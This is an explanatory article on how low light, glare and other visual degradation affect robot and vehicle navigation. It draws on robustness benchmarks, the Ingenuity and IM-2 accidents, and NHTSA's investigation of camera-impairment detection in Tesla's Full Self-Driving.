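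An outside reference for direction stops heading error from building up. *Improving the Accuracy of Stereo Visual Odometry Using Visual Illumination Estimation* (2016) reduced the error of a two-camera system by estimating the sun's position from images the system already had. Sunlight can therefore serve as a compass, even though it also causes misleading shadows. Indoors, robots more often correct their drift by recognising places.

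### Recognising a place by day and by night

A place-recognition system reduces each picture to a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and looks for the stored picture with the most similar list. At night the sky turns from the brightest part of a street scene to the darkest. Windows that looked dark against a sunlit wall may be bright against a dark one, so the contrast at their edges reverses. Street lamps light the buildings from below or from the side and cast shadows that don't exist by day. Noise and blur hide much of the fine detail that doesn't change between day and night.

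The system usually returns its closest match, even if that match is wrong. If its stored pictures come from both day and night, a night view of one street may resemble a night view of another more than it resembles the same street by day. A robot that steers from picture to picture would then head for the wrong target. In a map-building system, a false match can distort the map by joining two places that are far apart.

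Researchers usually measure this ability by Recall@N, which *SAGE* (2025) defines as the percentage of pictures for which at least one of the N best matches comes from the right place. Torii and colleagues introduced one long-standing test, Tokyo 24/7, in *24/7 Place Recognition by View Synthesis* (2015). They found that matching pictures across large changes in appearance is much easier if both show the scene from roughly the same viewpoint. Drift is therefore more serious in the dark, because a robot that has strayed from its route sees the scene from a different viewpoint as well as in different light.

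The Tokyo 24/7 dataset has 75,984 stored images and 315 test pictures taken by day, at sunset and at night, according to *Region Matters* (2026). A single score for the whole set can hide poor results at night. If each time of day makes up a third of the test pictures, a system that scores 98% by day and at sunset but 70% at night averages about 89%.

*DisPlace* (2026) reports results for each condition on Oxford RobotCar, a collection of repeated drives through Oxford. A match counts as correct if it is within about 5 metres. When the stored pictures came from a night drive, the weakest model found the right place for 42% of pictures taken at dusk and about 20% of those taken under overcast daytime skies. The strongest scored 92% at dusk and 88% to 89% under overcast skies. The gap between the two models was far larger than the strongest model's drop from dusk to day. A day-night change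 can make place recognition fail, but the images on this route still contained enough information to identify most places.

Event cameras have a wide dynamic range, but changes in lighting can still cause errors. *Ensemble-Based Event Camera Place Recognition Under Varying Illumination* (2025) tested several models on images reconstructed from event data. Recent models correctly identified 38% to 42% of places on average, compared with 24% to 25% for earlier ones such as NetVLAD. At night, even the best model, MegaLoc, identified only 16.9% of places from a single image. Matching a sequence of images can help because one misleading view has less effect on the result.

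### Missed objects and false stops

A learned navigation model doesn't have to track points or match places explicitly, but a dark or tinted image can produce combinations of features that its training images never produced. Training doesn't directly limit which movement the model outputs for these combinations, and the model outputs a movement even when the image is completely black.

In object navigation, a changed image can make the robot miss its target or stop at the wrong thing. Missing it once is often harmless, since the robot may get another view. Suppose the model recognises a chair in half of all views and the robot gets five independent views. It then finds the chair with a probability of

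1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ = 0.97

If poor light lowers the chance per view from 50% to 20%, the probability falls to 0.67. The same lamp leaves the same side of the chair in shadow each time, so real views aren't independent and repeated attempts help less than calculated here.

A false stop ends the episode. If a model wrongly stops in one step out of 1,000, it ends 18% of 200-step searches too early. If changed light raises the rate to one in 200, it ends 63% of them too early. A barely noticeable rise in false detections on single-image tests can therefore cut most long searches short.

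A model that relies on colour can fail when the lighting changes. If most of the bins in the training images are green, the model can score well by looking for green and learning little about shape. Under a warm lamp the green fades, and a robot using that model may drive past the bin. Depth doesn't change with the colour of the lamp, which may be why the model with depth data in the earlier *NavTrust* trial still reached its goal, though slowly, when a colour-only model failed. The two models also differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much of the failure was due to colour.

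### When the loop corrects an error

In a closed loop, the next image can reveal an error, but only if the software measures its position correctly from that image. Let e be a robot's sideways distance from the middle of a corridor. The camera system measures this distance with a constant error m, and at each step the robot corrects a fraction k of the measured distance:

e_{t+1} = e_t − k · (e_t + m)

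If m is zero and k is 0.2, a robot pushed 50 centimetres off course is about 5 centimetres off after ten steps. The loop corrects wheel slip or a single bad movement in the same way. But if a shadow along one wall makes m equal to 10 centimetres, the robot settles 10 centimetres from the middle. More steps or stronger corrections don't help, because the robot already measures its distance from the middle as zero.

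With visual odometry alone, the error isn't even constant, and it tends to grow until the robot correctly recognises a known place.

A learned model may also recover poorly from unfamiliar positions, and a simple calculation shows how light can make this worse. At each step, a robot on its route has a 1% chance of leaving it, and a robot off its route has a 20% chance of returning. In the long run it is off its route for

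0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 4.8%

of the time. If dim light doubles the chance of leaving, this share rises to 9%. If dim light also cuts the chance of returning to 5%, it rises to 29%. The ability to recover can thus matter more than the number of initial errors. This fits the large real-world gain that Suomela and colleagues got from training on the model's own errors.

A feedback loop also needs time and space to correct a wrong movement. A household robot that turns the wrong way can stop and look again, but an aircraft about to touch down can't.

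### Ingenuity's last flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated with a downward-facing black-and-white camera. According to NASA, its software predicted where surface features from earlier images should appear in the next one. It then used the difference between the predicted and actual positions to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, velocity and attitude (its tilt).

Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, showed how such corrections can cause errors. About 54 seconds after take-off, a fault in image delivery left later camera images with wrong timestamps. The software then compared each view with a prediction for a different moment and kept changing estimates that had been right. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth by up to 20 degrees, as Fierce Electronics' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* reports. It landed safely partly because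 it stopped using its camera for navigation just before touchdown. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*, the engineers designed it this way because they feared that dust raised by the rotors would obscure the images.

Ingenuity's 72nd and last flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 metres. Engineers had designed its navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, but the helicopter was now among steep sand ripples with few visible features. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, gives the sequence of events. The helicopter began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

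Photographs taken afterwards indicated that navigation errors had caused Ingenuity to touch down at a high sideways speed. The investigators think the helicopter most likely hit the slope of a ripple hard and tilted so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped.

Without usable images, speed errors build up quickly, even during a vertical hop of half a minute. If an aircraft on Mars relies on its motion sensors alone and its tilt estimate is wrong by 1 degree, it will count about 0.065 metres per second squared of gravity as sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, its speed estimate will be wrong by nearly 0.8 metres per second, so an attempt to descend vertically would leave it moving sideways at that speed. The 1-degree figure is only an illustration, and the actual tilt error may have been larger or smaller.

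Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first chief pilot, blamed the accident on "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes, though he noted that several scenarios fit the available data. Neither JPL's account nor the briefing reported by SpaceNews lists lighting as a cause. A low sun can bring out texture by casting small shadows, so the light probably affected how bland the sand looked, but there is no evidence that darkness or glare caused the crash or that different light would have prevented it. The accident is still good evidence that missing visual features can lead to a crash.

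### The IM-2 Moon landing

On 6 March 2025, Athena, an uncrewed lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines, landed near the Moon's south pole and ended up on its side in a crater. The mission, IM-2, lasted about 13 hours on the surface.

Two months later, chief executive Steve Altemus named three causes (Spaceflight Now, *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown*, 2025). The laser altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had given noisy readings. Low sun had produced long shadows and dim light over difficult terrain. The software that recognised craters relied on pictures taken from 100 kilometres up, which didn't accurately show how craters look from lower down in polar light.

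The lighting explanation is plausible. With the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, a crater rim 10 metres high casts a shadow 114 metres long on level ground, and the shadow changes direction as the sun moves around the horizon. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) notes that such changes make it hard to match craters consistently. *AI-Enabled Crater-Based Navigation for Lunar Mapping* (2025) tested another system on 15,283 simulated images. That system was robust to most lighting, though its error may have increased when the sun was within 10 degrees of the horizon. It was also unreliable over the Moon's dark plains, where craters are sparse. These simulations concern mapping from orbit and provide little evidence about the last minutes of a landing.

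*Getting Back Up*, a more detailed account by the company's engineers Crain, Fischer and colleagues, attributes the failure mainly to the altimeters. It reports that they returned either nothing or distances of less than a kilometre when Athena was 20 to 30 kilometres up. After three orbits, the controllers had to choose between further troubleshooting and landing while the lander's stored crater maps still covered its path. They chose to land, hoping that the laser signal would become usable closer to the ground.

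The signal didn't improve. Athena entered the horizontal part of its approach with an altitude error of about 400 metres and flew only 10 to 20 metres above the surface. A landing leg then hit a crater rim while the lander was still moving sideways.

The cameras did better than the altimeters. Crain and colleagues write that visual odometry worked as expected until the lander pitched over for its final approach, and that crater tracking worked down to an altitude of less than 10 kilometres. Hong, Jan and colleagues, also from the company, count more than 200 accepted crater measurements in the orbit before the descent. Just after the landing, Crain praised the crater tracking in "this very unusual lighting condition", according to Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* (2025). These accounts don't contradict Altemus, who criticised how craters looked at lower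 altitudes, but the low light has a much smaller proven role in the failure than the altimeters do.

The company's previous landing supports that ranking. In February 2024, a wiring fault stopped the laser altimeters on its lander Odysseus from firing, and a data-format error made a substitute sensor's readings unusable. Odysseus also touched down with too much sideways speed and ended up on its side. This shows that a lander can fail this way when its altimeters have faults unrelated to light, but it doesn't rule out an effect of lighting, because Odysseus too landed in the south polar region.

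A single camera can't easily replace an altimeter, because the shift between images depends on the ratio of speed to height. Ground features move across the image equally fast whether a lander flies at 20 metres per second at a height of 400 metres or at 1 metre per second at a height of 20. Craters of known size and position can resolve this ambiguity, but only if the software can still recognise them close to the ground. Low light could therefore have removed a possible backup for the altimeters, even if it wasn't the original fault.

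Light may also have contributed to the altimeter failure. Crain and colleagues found that the detectors registered ambient signals even when the laser was off, but they don't identify the source. If the source was reflected sunlight, the lighting affected the landing through the laser sensor as well as the cameras. NASA (2025) gives no cause in its statement on the end of the mission, so these explanations all come from the company that built the lander.

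Intuitive Machines has since added different types of altimeter and a speed sensor that doesn't depend on lighting. Its next lander, which Crain and colleagues expected to launch in late 2026, will head for Reiner Gamma, 7.5 degrees north of the Moon's equator. A successful landing there would be good evidence that the new altimeters work. It would provide little evidence of how well the cameras can handle polar shadows, because the sun can rise much higher at Reiner Gamma than at the pole.

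## How the loss of performance is measured

Neither accident shows how much the light mattered, because nobody can repeat the landing under a higher sun. In a simulator, researchers can run the same episodes twice and change only the light. The difference between the two success rates measures the loss, but it depends on how they simulated the bad light and which numbers they compare.

### Filters, simulated lamps and real lamps

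The easiest method is to alter the finished image just before it reaches the navigation model. Researchers call a standard alteration a corruption and usually apply it at fixed levels of severity. A corruption works with any simulator or recording, and it degrades images in the same way for every team that uses it.

Image filters don't fully reproduce changes in real lighting. A darkening filter makes shadows darker but leaves them in place, whereas switching from a ceiling lamp to a desk lamp moves every shadow. A filter also can't recover detail lost in the original exposure. If a bright window has the maximum pixel value of 255, halving it produces a flat patch of 128, while a real drop in daylight might make the garden outside visible. Filters can also be harsher than real darkness. Darkening an ordinary 8-bit image to a twentieth of its brightness leaves only about 13 brightness levels.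 A real camera would lengthen its exposure and keep far more levels, though with more blur and noise.

A simulator can instead re-render the scene, calculating a new image with different lamps, so that shadows, reflections and the weakening of light with distance all change together. But the simulated camera usually performs better than a real one, because it has no shot noise, motion blur or exposure delay unless someone programs them in. Another problem is that the original lighting can remain in the scene. Many simulated homes are scans of real buildings, with walls covered in photographs taken under the original lamps, so shadows from the day of the scan stay on the walls wherever the new lamps are.

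Changing the real light reproduces its full effect on the camera, including automatic exposure. Researchers can also measure the light level in lux with a meter, as in Suomela's test at 25 and 220 lux, so that another team can reproduce it. However, a real robot makes only dozens of runs, compared with hundreds or thousands in simulation, and its starting position varies slightly and daylight changes between runs. On public roads, researchers can't set the light and often have to rely on crash records.

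### RobustNav

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) ran an early filtering test in *ROBUSTNAV*. They trained agents on clean images from 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others, with seven visual corruptions: low light, motion blur, defocus, speckle noise, dirt or water on the lens ("spatter"), a cracked lens and a narrower field of view. Low light had five levels, and the main results are for the darkest.

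The agents had two tasks, object navigation and point-goal navigation, with about 1,100 episodes each. In point-goal navigation, the robot receives the coordinates of its goal, has a GPS and compass, and must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. For each task, the team trained one agent with colour images only and another with depth as well. These are their success rates in per cent.

| | Point goal, colour | Point goal, colour and depth | Object, colour | Object, colour and depth |
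|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Darkest level | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Worst spatter | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |

Low light hardly affected the point-goal agents, which were given the direction of the goal and mainly had to avoid furniture. It reduced the colour-only agent's successes by about two thirds in object navigation, which also requires recognising the target. Even so, low light and motion blur were the two mildest of the seven corruptions for colour-only agents in both tasks.

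The team also ran an object detector on single corrupted images from the simulator. Its mean average precision fell from 62.9 (out of 100) to 8.0 with spatter and 6.6 in low light. Low light was slightly worse than spatter for the detector but milder for the navigating agents, so ranking bad conditions by open-loop tests on single images is a poor guide to closed-loop driving.

The depth results are probably too favourable, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues corrupted only the colour images and left the depth readings perfect. They also note that simulated corruptions only approximate real ones. In *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, a 2022 follow-up, Rajic tested two successful entries from the previous year's Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition, under low light, blur, noise and other corruptions. Both did worse overall, but one coped easily with several corruptions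 because its designers had prepared it for them. A large loss in one agent is therefore weak evidence that another will lose as much.

### NavTrust

*NavTrust*, from March 2026, applied filters to the camera images of seven more recent agents. Its eight colour-image corruptions are low light with sensor noise, low light without it, motion blur, defocus, lens flare, spatter, a black disc over the middle of the picture, and frames that randomly go black.

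The low-light filter darkens the picture unevenly to imitate a room with a few local lamps. This is more realistic than dimming every pixel equally, but because the filter darkens the picture rather than the room, the darkness doesn't stay on the same wall when the robot turns. The noisy version also adds shot noise, read noise, row-by-row noise and rounding.

Three of the agents follow written directions and four search for objects. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images, while ETPNav, L3MVN, VLFM and WMNav also use depth. Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success rates by only about 6 to 7% on average. The black disc lowered the colour-only agents' success rates by 13 to 28%, and the black frames lowered them by 22 to 27%. Low light with noise caused their largest average loss, about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL.

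Low light ranked near the bottom in RobustNav but at the top for these agents. The added noise, which causes information loss, may explain part of the difference. The agents and the strength of the filters also differed, so the two rankings don't contradict each other.

VLFM was the agent most robust to damaged colour images. Its success rate changed by at most a couple of percentage points in low light, and it kept 94% of its normal rate on average across the eight corruptions. *NavTrust* attributes this to VLFM's separate depth-based map and its image-and-language model, which was pre-trained on varied real pictures. This explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of either feature.

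When the researchers added noise to the depth readings, the same agent's success rate fell from 50% to zero, and L3MVN's fell from 50% to 2%. Both drops were larger than any caused by low light. WMNav fell only from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav from 56% to 53% on one set of routes. Missing depth readings, like those caused by glass, lowered L3MVN to 25% and ETPNav to 37%. Depth data can protect a robot's performance in the dark only if the depth sensor works and the robot can tolerate its errors.

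The test doesn't show how often real depth readings become that noisy. Darkness and sunlight affect infrared depth cameras differently from colour cameras, so either condition could degrade the colour images while leaving the depth readings intact, or the reverse. *NavTrust* corrupted only one of the two at a time, but bright sun through a window could cause glare and noisy depth readings together, a harder test than either alone.

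The benchmark's physical trial, with one robot in a laboratory, gave similar results for two conditions. With randomly blacked-out frames, as in noisy low light, Uni-NaVid never reached the goal. ETPNav reached it, but took 52 steps instead of 25. The researchers apparently used the same image filters as in the simulator and didn't darken the laboratory. The trial therefore supports the advantage of depth on real hardware but doesn't show how either agent would perform in a dark room.

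### NaVid under simulated lamps

Wang, Xia and colleagues changed the lamps in the scene instead of filtering the picture in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025). Their simulator placed a walking humanoid robot in scanned buildings and gave it written directions. Three agents attempted 1,347 routes in buildings that weren't in the training set, under a bright panel (5,000 on the simulator's scale), a dim panel (300) and a lamp on the robot. The study compared the agents' success rates under these three lighting conditions.

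| Agent | Sensors | Bright panel | Dim panel | Robot's own lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | colour | 22.42% | 9.95% | 11.17% |
| CMA | colour and depth | 18.78% | 17.37% | 17.04% |
| RDP | colour and depth | 21.98% | 22.27% | 22.78% |

NaVid lost more than half its successes in dim light, and a lamp on the robot made little difference. Light from such a lamp can reflect off the wall ahead while the sides of the view stay dark. If the runs were independent, NaVid's 12.5-point loss has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain it. CMA's loss of 1.4 points is about one standard error and RDP's gain is smaller still, so either could be due to chance.

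NaVid's main problem was getting close to the goal rather than stopping there. Its oracle success rate, which counts every episode in which the robot passes close to the goal even if it doesn't stop, fell from 27.32% in bright light to 12.47% in dim light. When the robot did get close, it succeeded about 80% of the time in both conditions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to depth, but CMA and RDP had also been trained on images from this simulator, and NaVid hadn't. NaVid may also be unusually sensitive to how a scene is rendered. In a laboratory reconstructed with a different technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, it succeeded in 5.81% of episodes, compared with 26.78% for an RDP model that also hadn't been trained in that laboratory. The team suspects that rendering noise too faint for people to notice caused NaVid's poor performance.

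Chattopadhyay and colleagues provide better evidence that depth sensing helps, because their colour-only and depth agents were variants of one design. In object navigation at the darkest level, the colour-only variant lost 65% of its successes, while the depth variant lost 39% even with perfect depth readings.

The effect of dim light also depended on the building. On routes through buildings in the training set, dim light lowered NaVid's success rate by 7 percentage points, from 21.58% to 14.59%. A robot that works well in a familiar dim building may therefore do much worse in an unfamiliar one.

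### Three image encoders in one room

The loss can also depend on a single component. *LCLA* (February 2026) tested a third image encoder, SigLIP2, in addition to SigLIP and CLIP, with the same trained controller. These are the success rates in per cent at all five light levels in the re-rendered room.

| Encoder | Very low | Low | Default | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.8 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
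| SigLIP | 64.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 81.4 |

SigLIP2 was the best encoder at every level, and no encoder failed completely in very low light. The task was fairly easy, since the target was already in view and the robot only had to drive to it. The training images also included blur, noise, and random changes in colour and contrast. An agent that has to search several dark rooms could lose much more performance. The team also tested its method in 82 trials on a real robot, but didn't vary the light as a test condition.

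Each figure comes from about 360 runs (30 episodes for each of the room's 12 targets), so a difference between two light levels has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. SigLIP2's loss of 9.6 points in very low light is therefore probably real, but its gain of 4.3 points in high light could be due to chance.

Which encoder tolerates darkness best depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original success rate. CLIP lost the fewest percentage points (8.7, against 9.6 for SigLIP2 and 12.5 for SigLIP), but SigLIP2 lost the smallest share of its successes (12%, against 14% for CLIP and 16% for SigLIP). The gaps between CLIP and SigLIP2 are too small to settle either ranking. For someone who needs a robot to work in the dark, the success rate there matters more than the loss, and SigLIP2's is 17 points higher than CLIP's.

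### When two robots change places

An invented example shows how much such choices can change a ranking. Two robots attempt the same searches in normal light and in three worse conditions.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in normal light | 80% | 50% |
| Success in dim light | 72% | 44% |
| Success in glare | 72% | 44% |
| Success in near-darkness | 36% | 41% |
| Average of the three worse conditions | 60% | 43% |
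| Share of normal success kept, on average | 75% | 86% |
| Points lost in dim light | 8 | 6 |
| Share lost in dim light | 10% | 12% |

Robot A has the higher average success rate and loses a smaller share of its normal success rate in dim light, but Robot B loses fewer percentage points in dim light, keeps more of its normal performance on average, and does better in the worst condition. A paper could accurately report results that make either robot look more robust, depending on which measure it used.

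The right choice depends on where the robot will work. In a building that is always either normally lit or nearly dark, robot B reaches its goal more often overall only if the building is nearly dark more than 86% of the time. Robot A would be the better choice for most homes, and robot B for a warehouse where the lights stay off. But if failure in the dark is dangerous, an average over the whole day is the wrong basis for the decision.

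*NavTrust* summarises each agent by the share of normal performance that it keeps. Its performance retention score is

PRS = (1/K) Σ m_k / m_0

where K is the number of corruptions, m_k the success rate or SPL under corruption k, and m_0 the result on clean images. The score makes strong and weak agents comparable, but it can reward weakness. An agent that succeeds in 2% of episodes, whatever the light, has a perfect score of 1. *NavTrust* acknowledges this problem with very weak agents and also publishes the underlying success rates.

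Averaging can hide a dangerous condition too. An agent that always fails in noisy darkness, but is unaffected by the other seven colour corruptions, scores 0.875. The effect was milder in the room test in *LCLA*, where SigLIP2 lost an average of 1.6 points across the four altered light levels but 9.6 in very low light. Even reporting the worst result can miss dangerous conditions, because researchers test only a few light levels, and a deliberate search over lamp settings can find other dangerous ones.

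A loss reported as a percentage can be ambiguous. *NavTrust* describes PSL's loss in noisy low light as about 31%, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original success rate. If an agent normally succeeds 50% of the time, a loss of 30 percentage points leaves a success rate of 20%, while losing 30% of its successes leaves 35%.

### How dark is "very low"?

None of these simulated tests gives its light levels in lux. RobustNav numbers its levels from 1 to 5, *LCLA* only names them, and *NavTrust* uses a severity scale from 0 to 1, set to 0.5 for some datasets and 0.6 for another. Two conditions with the same severity number aren't necessarily equally bad, so making the spatter filter weaker and the darkening filter stronger could reverse their ranking.

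The bright panel in the NaVid test was about 17 times as strong as the dim one, but that ratio alone isn't enough to tell how dark the dim scene was. Real light can fall by the same factor from 500 to 30 lux, which turns a well-lit office into a dim room, or from 50,000 to 3,000 lux, which is still ample daylight for a camera. Which case a simulated test resembles depends on how the simulated camera converts light into pixel values.

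It would be more useful to report the light level, in lux, at which a robot's success rate falls below a required value, along with the camera's exposure limits. A building manager could then check a corridor with a light meter, which isn't possible when the success rate is given at "severity 0.6".

### How many episodes are enough

Measuring a small loss in success rate takes many episodes. At a success rate of about 50%, a 3-point loss is twice its standard error only if there are about 2,200 independent runs at each light level. Running the same episodes at both light levels and comparing them one by one can reduce this number. Suppose that, of 1,000 episodes, 40 fail only in dim light and 20 fail only in bright light. The loss is 2 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating the two sets of runs as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. The one-by-one comparison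 requires the outcome of each episode, which a table of success rates doesn't include.

Repeating runs in one room doesn't show how results vary between rooms. A model might fail to detect a black chair against one dark wall but find it easily against another. The roughly 360 runs per light level in *LCLA* all took place in one room, so their standard error doesn't include variation between rooms. The 1,347 routes in the NaVid test covered several buildings, but routes in the same building share walls and furniture, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than a calculation that assumes independent routes would give.

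### Collisions that the success rate leaves out

In a success rate, a robot that stops safely because it can't see and one that drives into a glass table both count as failures. For a robot that works around people, that difference may matter more than a few percentage points in the success rate.

Two agents with nearly equal success rates can differ widely in how often the robot falls. Under the bright panel, NaVid succeeded on 22.42% of routes and RDP on 21.98%, but the humanoid robot fell in 8.61% of NaVid's episodes and 18.75% of RDP's. Wang and colleagues count a fall when the robot tilts too far or its body drops too low. They also record when it gets stuck, meaning it hardly moves or turns for 50 steps. Their table of lighting results leaves out both measures, so RDP's steady success rate in dim light doesn't show that it walked as safely there.

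At the default light level in *LCLA*, the version with SigLIP2 succeeded in 80.5% of runs and collided in 15.5%, so about four fifths of its failures were collisions. For the other light levels, *LCLA* reports only success rate and SPL. If collisions made up the same share of failures in very low light, they would rise from 15.5% to about 23% of runs. But a robot that can't find its target might instead wander until time runs out, in which case collisions would rise less.

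Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted movements that failed because the robot had hit something, and found more of them when images had defocus blur or speckle noise. Their object-navigation agents also stopped in the wrong place more often. This breakdown does not cover low light.

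## Road vehicles that do not notice their cameras are impaired

A robot or car must detect that its cameras have a poor view before it can respond by stopping safely or calling for help. Engineers call this ability degradation detection. It matters especially in cars with driver assistance, because these systems rely on a person to take over when the view is too poor. A driver may not realise that anything is wrong while the car is steering smoothly.

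Poor camera visibility and the failure to detect it are separate problems. A car whose cameras show only 40 metres of road in fog has the first problem, but it can compensate by slowing down. If it keeps driving at motorway speed, it has the second problem as well. Better cameras or extra sensors can help with poor visibility, but detecting it requires software that estimates how reliable the image is.

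Camera impairment is difficult to detect because an object detector gives the same output, no vehicle ahead, for an empty road and for a road hidden by dust. Detecting it therefore requires other evidence, such as a sudden loss of contrast, a large saturated patch, or a car ahead that vanishes from one frame to the next.

### Missed detections, false alarms and warning time

A degradation detector can be wrong in two ways. In a missed detection, the view is too poor for safe driving but the system doesn't recognise it. In a false alarm, the system reports a poor view when the view is good enough. Engineers measure each as a share:

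missed detection rate = missed / (missed + correctly detected)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correctly left alone)

Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer poor views are missed but causes more false alerts. Because poor views are rare, even a small false alarm rate can make most alerts false. Suppose 1,000 of every million minutes of driving have a dangerously poor view, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would give 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system.

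False alarms can be dangerous if the car brakes at each alert. By May 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in recent Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed its investigation in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard. These complaints concern unexpected braking in general, not visibility alerts, but they show why a manufacturer might hesitate to lower the threshold for alerts.

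A correct alert can still come too late. The warning time is the interval between the alert and the moment when the car would hit something if nobody reacted. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a car travels 60 metres in two seconds. To stop, it needs

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that comes to 45 + 64 = 109 metres. The table shows what happens if a stationary car blocks the road.

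| Warning time | Distance to the obstacle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 95 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 59 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | stops with 11 m to spare |

A two-second warning therefore hardly reduces the speed at impact, because the driver takes three quarters of that time to react. A driver who is looking away from the road takes even longer.

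In dense fog, an alert about an obstacle can't come early enough. If a driver can see only 50 metres, the same formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 65 kilometres per hour. The system has to warn the driver or slow the vehicle when the view deteriorates, before it detects any obstacle.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary streets, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view is degraded.

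On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all with FSD switched on. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. That car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

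On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. The case now covered nine incidents, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, was now more specifically a failure to detect when the cameras were impaired and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had the same problem and also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

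Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. Tesla's analysis later found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been on the cars.

That finding is weak evidence for the update. An earlier alert could "affect" a crash without preventing it, and the analysis implies that the other six crashes would have happened much as they did. Three out of nine also doesn't establish a success rate of one third, because crashes that came to a regulator's attention aren't a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

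In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that opened the second phase, nevertheless extends the agency's concerns about the original system to the updated one. It also adds six recent incidents for analysis, which NHTSA calls potentially related.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

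On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote explains that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

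Under this definition, the same low sun can count as reduced visibility for one car and not for another, depending on how well each camera adjusts. An ordinary dark road may not count if the headlights light it well enough. The definition suits an inquiry into warnings, since a car needn't warn about rain that its wipers can remove. But it makes reduced-visibility crashes harder to count, because someone must first establish what the camera could still detect.

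The most useful questions concern timing. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA wants the intervals between

- the obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it,
- recognition and the decision to stay on or switch off,
- first detection and any alert to the driver,
- the alert and the system switching off.

A delay at any of these stages leaves less distance for braking. If a dust cloud comes into view 120 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, and the system takes two seconds to recognise it and alert the driver, the car is then 60 metres from the dust. By the time the driver reacts 1.5 seconds later, the car is 15 metres away and hasn't begun to brake. It enters the cloud at almost full speed, even though the system detected the dust and gave an alert.

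NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The two distances can differ, because detecting an object is a different task from classifying it as a stopped lorry. The agency requests the numbers of correct, missed and false detections for two versions of the degradation detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Those numbers would be enough to calculate both error rates defined above, at least for Tesla's own test data.

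Several of the agency's questions are about the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks why and whether Tesla tested the effect on safety. A driver watching the road is more likely to miss a silent yellow message, though it is also less annoying when the alarm is false. The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that may react more slowly when the view disappears.

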